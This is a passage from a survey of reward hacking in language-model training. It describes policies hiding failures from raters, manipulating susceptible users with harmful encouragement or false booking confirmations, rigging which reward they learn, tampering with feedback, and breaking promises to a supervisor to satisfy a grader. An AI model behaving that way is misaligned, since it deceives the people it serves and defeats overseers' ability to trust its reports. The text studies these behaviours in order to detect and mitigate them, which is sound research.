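When Wen and colleagues trained a policy on correctness itself, its accuracy improved and its remaining errors fooled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. However, the programming result follows partly from the experiment's design, because the researchers made the reward resemble people's own checks. The reading result applies to hurried judges, since people had three minutes for passages that averaged 5,000 tokens and take about 15 minutes to read. But many real ratings come from users who spend even less time.

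### When raters see only part of the work

More time doesn't help people judge an AI's work if they can't see part of it. Someone who asks an AI agent to install software may see a short log but not everything the agent did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what training does in such cases.

Let $G(s)$ be the true value of what happened, $s$. The rater sees only some evidence of $s$, considers everything that could have produced that evidence, and averages their values, weighted by how likely each seems. The result is the rater's estimate, $G_{\text{obs}}(s)$. If raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with these estimates as scores, a reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$, apart from a constant. Direct preference optimization has the same problem.

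For any policy $\pi$, let $J(\pi)$ be the average true value of its work and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ the average value as raters see it. The difference between them is

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = E^+(\pi) - E^-(\pi)$$

where $E^+$ is the average amount by which raters overestimate the work and $E^-$ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Now compare the policy that does the best work with the policy whose work looks best, assuming that neither is best on both measures. Switching to the one that looks best raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so the left side grows. Either overestimation must then increase or underestimation must decrease.

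Lang's group uses the term "deceptive inflation" when a policy looks better and raters overestimate it more. They use "overjustification" when a policy reduces raters' underestimation but does worse work as a result. Both can occur when an agent installs software. The two examples below are adapted from theirs, with invented numbers.

In one example, installation works half the time, and the log always shows a success. A success is worth 10, a reported failure −5, and a hidden failure −6, because nobody knows to fix it. If the log shows neither success nor failure, the rater thinks there is a 90% chance that the agent never tried, which is worth 0, and a 10% chance that it hid a failure. The rater therefore values such a log at −0.6.

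In the other, installation always works and is worth 10, but the log stays empty unless the agent turns on detailed logging, which subtracts 2 for clutter. When the log is empty, the rater thinks there is a 60% chance that installation succeeded and a 40% chance that the agent never tried.

| What the agent does | True value | Value as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable installation, reports failures | 2.5 | 2.5 |
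| Unreliable installation, hides failures | 2.0 | 4.7 |
| Reliable installation, silent log | 10 | 6 |
| Reliable installation, detailed log | 8 | 8 |

Training favors hiding failures when the rater is too trusting and needless logging when the rater is too suspicious, so telling raters to be more suspicious doesn't solve both problems. In the example, hiding failures increases the reward unless the rater suspects it more than 83% of the time, and detailed logging increases the reward whenever the rater's trust in a silent log is below 80%.

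If developers know what raters believe when they see each kind of evidence, they can try to infer true values from the ratings. Lang and colleagues tried this on four small cases where ordinary training had failed. It led to the best policy in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. Ratings don't always contain enough information for this to work. In the example, a developer can learn from the ratings that a silent log is worth −0.6 on average. This fits values of 0 for not trying and −6 for a hidden failure, but it fits −1 and +3 equally well, and a developer who inferred +3 would reward hiding failures. Developers can avoid guessing what raters believe by showing them the full record in at least some cases, but this takes more of the raters' time.

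### Changing what users do and report

Ratings from a product's users, such as those OpenAI added to GPT-4o's training, carry the further risk that the policy learns to treat users differently from one another, because they reveal a lot about themselves in conversation. A policy usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its response.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with simulated users. Over several rounds, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model that already had safety training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from language models playing the users. These users told a therapy chatbot about harmful impulses, wanted to book tickets through a tool that failed, were deciding whether to do something harmful, or asked political questions.

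Within a few rounds, the policy was encouraging harmful impulses, confirming bookings that had failed, and agreeing with extreme political views. The false confirmations worked because users couldn't see that the tool had failed. In the conversations about decisions, the policy began leaving out the drawbacks of the harmful option, and many more users chose it. The researchers had designed these users to enjoy that choice at first and then rate the chatbot more highly.

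The researchers then made only a small share of the therapy chatbot's users susceptible, meaning that these users gave positive ratings to harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the policy learned to encourage those users' harmful impulses while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Suppose sound advice earns +1 from 98% of users and −1 from the other 2%, while harmful encouragement earns the opposite. Giving everyone sound advice then averages 0.96, and giving everyone harmful encouragement averages −0.96. A policy that gives each user whichever response they rate highly averages 1.00, and no rating penalizes it. Because so few conversations change, an average over all users hardly reveals the harm.

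The safeguards had mixed results:

- Mixing in standard safety data, even as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm. It did improve scores on safety tests, which made the policy look safer than it was.
- Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking conversations, however, the policy stopped making false confirmations and began discouraging users from booking.
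- Two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity often showed little change after training. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores were no different from the original model's.

The experiment shows that a policy can find and exploit susceptible users, but not how often this happens in real products. No real people took part, and Williams and colleagues concede that the users who enjoyed harmful choices were unrealistic. The conversations also lasted only one or two turns, so the results provide little evidence about whether a policy could change what people want over months. Conversations of up to ten turns made training too unstable to test this.

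### Choosing the question that leads to an easier goal

A policy could also influence people's judgments so that the reward model learns to value something easier to achieve. Ordinary policy updates treat the reward model as fixed, so they don't directly reward this, but an agent that plans ahead while its reward is still being learned has a reason to do it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two conditions that limit this steering.

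In one example, a child is deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor and will adopt the goal recommended by whichever parent they ask first. Succeeding as a banker is worth 10 and succeeding as a doctor is worth 1, because banking is easier to do well in. Whether the child can influence the outcome depends on what the parents would say.

| What the parents would say | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Type of learning |
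|---|---|---|---|
| The same thing, with either career equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Independent answers, each equally likely to be either career | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| "Banker" from the mother, "doctor" from the father | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

Learning is **unriggable** if the agent's behavior can't change the reward function it expects to learn. Formally, if $R$ is the reward function it ends up with and $h$ is what has happened so far, then

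$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid h, \pi]$$

must be the same for every policy $\pi$. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask. The child then asks the mother and gets 10 instead of 1.

The child still asks the mother even if doing so takes away 1 point, because 9 is more than 1. Asking the father would score higher by either standard, 10 instead of 9 for a banker and 1 instead of 0 for a doctor, so the child accepts a guaranteed loss in order to choose the standard.

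Learning is **uninfluenceable** if facts about the world determine the right reward function and the agent's actions can only reveal those facts. If $\mu$ stands for one way the world might be, this means

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

If the parents always agree, the right career is settled before the child asks either one. But if they answer independently, they may disagree, and then the right career depends on whom the child asks. The expected answer is the same for both parents, so the child can't rig the result, but can still influence it by choosing whom to ask.

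Uninfluenceable learning is always unriggable, but unriggable learning can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the flip, the agent can swap the goals, so that it earns its reward when the other side wins. The process is unriggable because the chance of ending up with "white wins" as the goal is 50% either way, but after the swap the agent can earn its reward by losing on purpose.

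Armstrong and colleagues also tested a simulated agent in a case where both parents would say "doctor". Until it asked, the agent gave each career equal weight, so it valued the banker's money at 5. The agent went directly to the money without asking either parent.

Their remedy is to have the agent pursue the goal it would have learned by following a fixed default plan, such as always asking the mother. The agent then can't gain by asking someone else or by not asking. But developers must specify the plan in advance, and the agent must predict its result. The researchers also warn that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, which is a serious limitation because developers collect new judgments during training to correct mistakes they didn't foresee.

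### Asking about an action the policy did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the policy draw two actions independently at each step. The policy carries out one, and a person rates the other. Training uses the rating only to update the probability of the rated action.

Suppose an assistant can do useful work, which deserves a rating of 1, or manipulate its user, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to any rating the user gives at that moment. The policy does each half the time. In ordinary training, manipulation gets 10 and work gets 1. With decoupled approval, the user gives half the ratings of each action while being manipulated. Work then averages $1 + 5 = 6$ and manipulation averages $0 + 5 = 5$, so training favors work.

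The general argument is short. Let $k$ be the action the person rates, $\delta(k)$ the rating it deserves, and $c$ the distortion caused by the action the policy carried out. The average update to the policy is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(k)+c)\,\nabla\ln\pi(k)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(k)\,\nabla\ln\pi(k)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\ln\pi(k)\big]$$

The last term separates because the policy draws the two actions independently. It equals zero because the probabilities always add up to one, so raising some lowers others by the same total. The distortion therefore has no effect on average.

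The researchers tested the method in a simulated 3D world, where an agent collected apples and could disturb the objects that stored its feedback. The table shows how often the agent tampered with its feedback and how much true reward it earned.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
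| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from using approval, even without decoupling. A person who approves an action is supposed to consider its long-term consequences, so the agent only needs to maximize the immediate rating and gains nothing by setting up later chances to tamper. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. However, a pretrained network supplied the approval, and a real person may not foresee an action's consequences as well.

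The proof also assumes that the distortion adds the same amount to every rating. This might hold for a user in an unusually good mood, but not for one the policy has persuaded to value flattery, because that user would rate flattering responses higher than others. Decoupled approval therefore protects better against a uniform rise in ratings than against changes in what users value.

### Models that act on beliefs about the grader

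A policy can mislead people simply because training reinforced misleading responses. Models may also form beliefs about what scores them, such as a reward model or a testing program, and act on those beliefs, which researchers call reward-seeking. OpenAI's post *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking. A model can exploit a flaw in its scoring out of habit, without considering the grader, and a reward-seeking model can behave well as long as it believes good behavior earns reward.

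Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a model that follows its developers' wishes behaves the same as one that follows the grader's whenever the two agree. In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, published a method for telling them apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented articles and memos. One copy's documents described the grader as rewarding a certain coding style and users as preferring the opposite, while the other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The researchers then measured how much more often the model used the style when the documents attributed that preference to the grader rather than to users.

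Stating the preferences in a prompt would have been simpler, but a model might not believe the prompt or might recognize a test. It also matters that the grader's preferences conflict with another party's. Otherwise, a model might adopt the grader's style only because it inferred that users wanted that style too.

The researchers applied this method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different points before any safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, the models' choices changed much less. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

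Another experiment put honesty in conflict with completing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents: grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Documents: grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
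| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Before it trained on any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time. Training on documents that described a grader rewarding honesty made it far more honest, although the same documents described leadership as wanting the task done. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues tested it on two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks. On short tasks, this training raised the average gap in the grader's favor from 33 to 86 percentage points for one model and from 2 to 15 for the other. They also trained three models, each to please a known party. The method identified the right party on short tasks, but on three other tests the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute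 this to that model's weak training.

The upward trend comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks. The method needed extensive adjustment, so a small gap in another model could mean that the model does little reward-seeking or that the documents didn't change its beliefs. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in other ways. Because the documents mostly described an automatic code grader, the study is only indirect evidence about models trained against human preferences.

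Newer models show signs of related behavior. Højmark's group cites Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. To steer future rewards deliberately, as the child does by choosing a parent, a model would also have to consider how training affects it. Apollo Research reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 sometimes considers how its actions during training shape its future behavior.

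## Watching a training run and limiting exploitation

The reward model's score rises whether the policy is really improving or exploiting the reward model. Tests before training can't rule out exploitation, because they cover only responses that already exist. During the run, developers therefore need measurements that training doesn't optimize.

Developers record the proxy score and the KL divergence from the reference policy in every run, but neither shows whether the responses are improving. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) notes that both curves can look normal throughout the decline in true quality that Gao and colleagues measured. Developers often skip the outside evaluation that would reveal this decline, or run it only on the finished model.

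### Measuring quality from outside

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on medical questions. An inexpensive language model supplied the reward by checking each answer against a rubric, a list of written criteria. Every 20 training steps, this judge and a stronger one from another company graded the policy's answers to a separate set of medical questions. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. The stronger judge's score then fell, averaging 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%.

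The stronger judge cost 20 times as much, which is too expensive for scoring every training response but affordable at intervals. Yang and colleagues compare the direction of the two judges' score curves and ignore the size of the gap between them, because one judge may simply be stricter. A constant difference in strictness can't make one score fall while the other rises. The comparison can still mislead if the stronger judge's errors change along with the policy's style.

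It is hard to predict how soon a run will go wrong. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), a policy based on the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 started getting worse after about 10,000 steps, and one based on the 9-billion-parameter version after about 1,500. About 1,100 steps later, the larger policy's proxy score also collapsed, and its win rate fell to zero. A policy based on Qwen showed no such decline.

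Averages can also hide a problem that affects only some prompts. *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) compared responses to the same prompts at successive checkpoints. In 3 of 12 settings, the reward rose while quality fell on some prompts, although the averages showed nothing wrong.

A stronger judge is usually still a language model, so developers also need new human comparisons. They can ask people to choose between the current policy's responses and those of an earlier checkpoint, then compare the choices with the reward model's predictions. Suppose the reward model predicts that people will prefer the current responses 75% of the time, but they prefer them in only 52% of 400 comparisons. The margin of error is about 5 points, so most of the predicted improvement isn't real.

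### Length, repeated phrases and disagreement

A simple program can track average length, common opening words, the share of responses with lists, and words the policy uses much more often than the reference policy does. The training comparisons provide a baseline. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in their dialogue data were lists, so the raters showed no overall preference for them. After reinforcement learning, about half of the policy's responses were lists.

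In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied when exploitation begins by adding a bonus to a judge's score whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as self-praise or certain words. In six of eight runs the policy learned to exploit the bonus, starting between steps 68 and 478. Exploitation tended to start sooner when the feature accompanied good answers more often early in training. An AI agent that compared early and late responses, without access to the bonus, estimated the starting point to within 20 steps on average. Monitors that examined each step in isolation missed three of the six cases, because a stock phrase looks harmless in a single response.

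Disagreement among reward models is another warning sign. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models trained on the same comparisons agreed less about the policy's responses as the policy's training went on. But disagreement is a poor measure of quality when it is low. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) found that the correlation between two reward models' disagreement and true quality was only −0.05 for ordinary responses, but −0.70 for responses from a policy trained to make the two disagree.

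The table gives a first guess at what each symptom means. Several can occur together.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy score rises while outside quality falls | The policy is exploiting errors in the reward model | Return to the best checkpoint and read the highest-scoring responses since then |
| Automatic judges report progress but people don't | The judges share the reward model's errors, or people can't see the difference | Give raters more time and sources, then compare again |
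| Responses grow longer without improving | The reward model favors length | Compare scores for long and short responses to the same prompt |
| One phrase or theme spreads across prompts | Training is amplifying a small bonus | Penalize it, and collect pairs in which only one response has it |
| Reward models disagree more and more | Responses have become unlike those that people compared | Have people judge the disputed responses and refit |
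| KL divergence jumps | An unstable update or a newly found exploit | Inspect responses from before and after the jump |
| Proxy score and outside quality both collapse | Training has become unstable | Return to an earlier checkpoint and use smaller updates |

### Penalties written during the run

Baldo and colleagues saw several of these symptoms when they trained a 35-billion-parameter policy for 200 steps on each of two tasks. In one, the policy wrote the next reply in a counseling conversation, and the reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' annotations. In the other, it wrote short stories, and the reward model was trained on people's preferences between stories. The researchers measured counseling quality with MindEval, a benchmark in which one language model plays a patient and another rates the conversation from 1 to 6.

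When the policy was trained with the reward model alone, its reward score kept rising, but counseling quality peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. The share of replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, much as "galactic" spread through the stories. The policy's written reasoning also became repetitive, although the reward model never scored it. In the story task, the share of reasoning that named the prompts' source, a Reddit forum, rose from 1% to 59%.

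Their method, Dynalize, turns such patterns into penalties without interrupting training:

1. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses, with labels showing which scored above the average for their prompt.
2. It looks for a flaw in the high-scoring responses and writes a rule against it. The method accepts at most one new rule at a time, and only if the flaw appears for at least two prompts and no existing rule covers it.
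3. A smaller language model checks every training response against all the current rules.
4. The method drops a rule when none of the sampled responses breaks it.

If a response $y$ to prompt $x$ breaks $k$ of the current rules, its reward is

$$r(x,y) - 0.5\,k$$

Suppose a reward model gives 1.4 to a counseling reply that opens with "Okay" and asks three questions at once, and 0.9 to a plainer reply. Training on these scores alone favors the first reply. If rules penalize both habits, the first reply's reward drops to 0.4, and training favors the plainer one.

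| Outside measure of quality | Reward model alone | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Counseling (1–6), best checkpoint | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| Counseling, after 200 steps | 3.37 | 3.80 |
| Stories (0–100), best checkpoint | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Stories, after 200 steps | 54.8 | 60.5 |

The penalized policies did better on both tasks despite lower reward model scores. About half of their advantage in counseling late in training came from one of MindEval's five ratings, which covers natural, unformulaic language and is closest to what the rules target. The language model that wrote the rules also graded the conversations, but the advantage was at least as large when two other models regraded them. The evidence would be stronger with human judges and more than one counseling run per method.

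Dynalize can only react to a pattern that has already appeared, so replies opening with "Okay" spread just as fast as before until a rule covered them. The judge sees only one reply at a time, so it has to penalize every such opening, although only overuse is a problem. Some of the 20 counseling rules discourage reassuring patients or restating what they said. A counselor may have good reason to do either, so a clinician should review the rules.

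Baldo and colleagues also tried training on longer conversations, with up to four replies to a simulated patient. They thought the reward model might penalize repetition if its input included the policy's earlier replies, but quality still rose and then fell.

### Retraining on the exploits

Baldo and colleagues also used the rules to test a more direct remedy, correcting the reward model itself. They paired each of a set of high-scoring responses that broke no rules with a response to the same prompt that broke at least one, and labeled the response that broke no rules as better. They added about 15,000 of these pairs to the roughly 30,000 examples in the reward model's original training data. The model's accuracy on the test set barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%.

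As a new policy trained against the corrected reward model, counseling quality again rose and then fell while the reward score kept rising. Most of the exploits were new. The correction seems to have worked on the behaviors it targeted, but the policy exploited other errors that the accuracy test had not detected.

The corrective pairs, however, may have reinforced the original reward model's other biases, because each clean response had to score in that model's top quarter. Another weakness is that the labels came from the rules instead of fresh human judgments. One automated round of correction wasn't enough in this experiment, but several rounds with human comparisons might do better.

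### Stopping early

The easiest defense is to keep the checkpoint with the best outside score. In the counseling run, this would have kept the policy that scored 3.69, which is better than 3.37 but below the 3.92 achieved with penalties. Developers should choose the checkpoint on one set of prompts and report its quality on another, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high.

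Stopping early also leaves the reward's weakness in place. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a policy trained on reasoning problems and rewarded based on another model's answers to questions about each solution. The policy eventually learned to make that model answer "Yes" for wrong solutions, and its accuracy collapsed while the reward rose. Stopping before this happens avoids the collapse, but the policy would exploit the same flaw if training continued.

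When the reward comes from a rubric, the policy's own probabilities can indicate when to stop training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared how probable those answers were with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. In four runs, this measure correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with scores from a panel of three stronger models, and it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in those scores. It requires no outside judge, but developers would have to adapt it for a reward model that has no written criteria.

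### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, so an error in one has less influence. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

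Suppose the five models score one response 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and all score another response 1.2. Ranking by average score puts the first response ahead, 1.6 to 1.2, because one model gave it a 4. Ranking by lowest score puts the second ahead, 1.2 to 1. Subtracting half the variance from the average also puts the second ahead, because the first response's variance of 1.44 lowers its score to 0.88, while the second has no variance and stays at 1.2.

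Taking the lowest score from several reward models requires their scores to be on a common scale. Training on comparisons doesn't ensure this, because adding the same amount to all of a model's scores for a prompt leaves the differences between them unchanged. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small term to the loss that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero.

Coste and colleagues measured true quality with a gold reward model and reversed 25% of the training labels to imitate human disagreement. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 responses, averaging still led to overoptimization, but the two cautious methods did not. Ensembles improved final quality by up to about 75% over single reward models. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods also needed a KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent overoptimization. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which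 noticeably reduced quality.

Eisenstein and colleagues used real human comparisons for two of their three tasks and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They varied the random seeds used for fine-tuning (training on the comparisons) and for pretraining (the earlier training on general text). When best-of-n used a single reward model to choose a summary, a larger reward model scored that summary above the starting policy's 85.3% of the time. The figure was 87.3% with an ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning seed and 90% with one that varied the pretraining seed.

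But even the most varied ensembles did not end reward hacking. Policies trained against them still overused lists, and their summaries doubled in length. All the reward models favored these features, so the ensemble had no disagreement to penalize. If the members' errors have equal variance and a correlation of $\rho$, averaging $k$ models multiplies the error variance by

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}$$

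With $\rho = 0.5$, five models reduce the variance by 40%, and no number of models can reduce it by more than half. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves the related result that a growing ensemble leads to the policy that is best for the average reward model, which still contains any bias the ensemble's members share.

The main drawback of an ensemble is the compute needed to train and run several models, and varying the pretraining takes much more compute than varying only the fine-tuning. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduced the compute by giving one reward model three output layers, which worked about as well as three separate models. But output layers that share a network probably share many of its errors. In Abahana's experiments, the rate of reward hacking under aggressive training fell from 14.45% to about 11% with a penalty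 for uncertainty. The 95% interval for the higher figure runs from 10.2% to 18.8%, so the difference could be due to chance.

### Attacking the reward model first

Adversarial training is meant to find a reward model's errors before the policy being trained exploits them. Bukharin and colleagues trained a separate attacking policy to write responses that the target reward model scored above average but a second reward model scored very low. They kept the responses for which the gap between the two models' scores was unusually large, paired each with an ordinary response labeled as better, and added about 1,000 such pairs to the training data. They then retrained the target reward model and repeated the attack.

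The attack exposed flaws in leading reward models. One gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, another to long text with gibberish in the middle, and a third to text without punctuation. Human judges confirmed that in 79% to 100% of the attacks on these models, the reward model scored the worse response higher.

After two rounds of retraining, the attack no longer succeeded, and policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. In a test with a gold reward model, their best quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was being able to train safely for longer. Accuracy on the original RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so a standard test again barely reflected a change that mattered in training.

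The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. It misses any response that both reward models overrate, and adding many more than 1,000 attack examples made the resulting policies worse. Baldo and colleagues' retraining experiment is consistent with these results, since removing known errors can delay exploitation without ending it.

### Ignoring irrelevant features

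Developers can also try to stop the reward model from learning irrelevant features. Correcting for one specific feature is easy, but it addresses only that feature. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), a policy trained with a length penalty still exploited its reward model in other ways, for example with overly cautious replies.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* proposes a correction that doesn't require naming the features. Its reward model scores each response by adding up a few active components. Each component also has a weight shared across all responses, and training pushes most of these weights toward zero. This is meant to keep components that help explain people's choices in general and discard those that help only by coincidence. The method needs only one reward model, so it avoids much of the computation an ensemble requires.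 The paper reports less overoptimization than with ordinary reward models, but a component that captures a consistent bias in the comparisons could still keep its weight, because the bias predicts raters' choices as reliably as real quality does.

### Replacing the reward model with checks or rubrics

In math and code, automatic checks avoid the errors of a learned scorer, but they can still reward the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of reward hacking that a check of the final answer gives a lucky guess with invented reasoning the same reward as a valid proof. A coding agent with access to the tests that score it may also change them.

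Even a few checked answers can help when most of the reward comes from a judge. In the experiment from *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* in which accuracy collapsed, giving the evaluator the correct answer for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. This works only if some prompts have known answers, and most counseling and fiction prompts don't.

For such tasks, many developers use rubrics, whose criteria people can read and change, unlike a reward model's weights. But Baldo and colleagues note that psychiatrists agree poorly even when they rate responses with the same rubric. Experiments in 2026 also showed that policies exploit rubrics too.

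Mahmoud and colleagues separated errors in applying a rubric from gaps in the rubric. They trained policies with a weak or a strong language model as the judge and had a panel of three stronger models check its verdicts. On medical questions, among criteria that the weak judge had just started to mark as satisfied, the share that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong judge, this share stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak judge often gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion or merely mentioned the right topic.

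Using a stronger judge did not fix the gaps in the rubric. The panel preferred the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the original model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not. Training had made answers more complete but also less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. Criteria that rewarded including something made up 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, so adding material usually raised the score. Language models made all these judgments, and people might disagree with some of them, but the same panel made both comparisons and only the rubric changed.

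*RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing flawed criteria before training. Yang and colleagues instead drop a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single criterion counts toward the reward every time. All responses to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, which keeps their scores comparable.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken this method. If three criteria reward the same habit and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, all three are removed together only 12.5% of the time. Dropping them as a group raises that to 50%.

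Randomly dropping rubric criteria during training requires no extra calls to the judge, but it only slows the decline. On science questions, the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter policy fell 21.5 points from its peak when training used the full rubric, and 16.4 points when about half the criteria were dropped.
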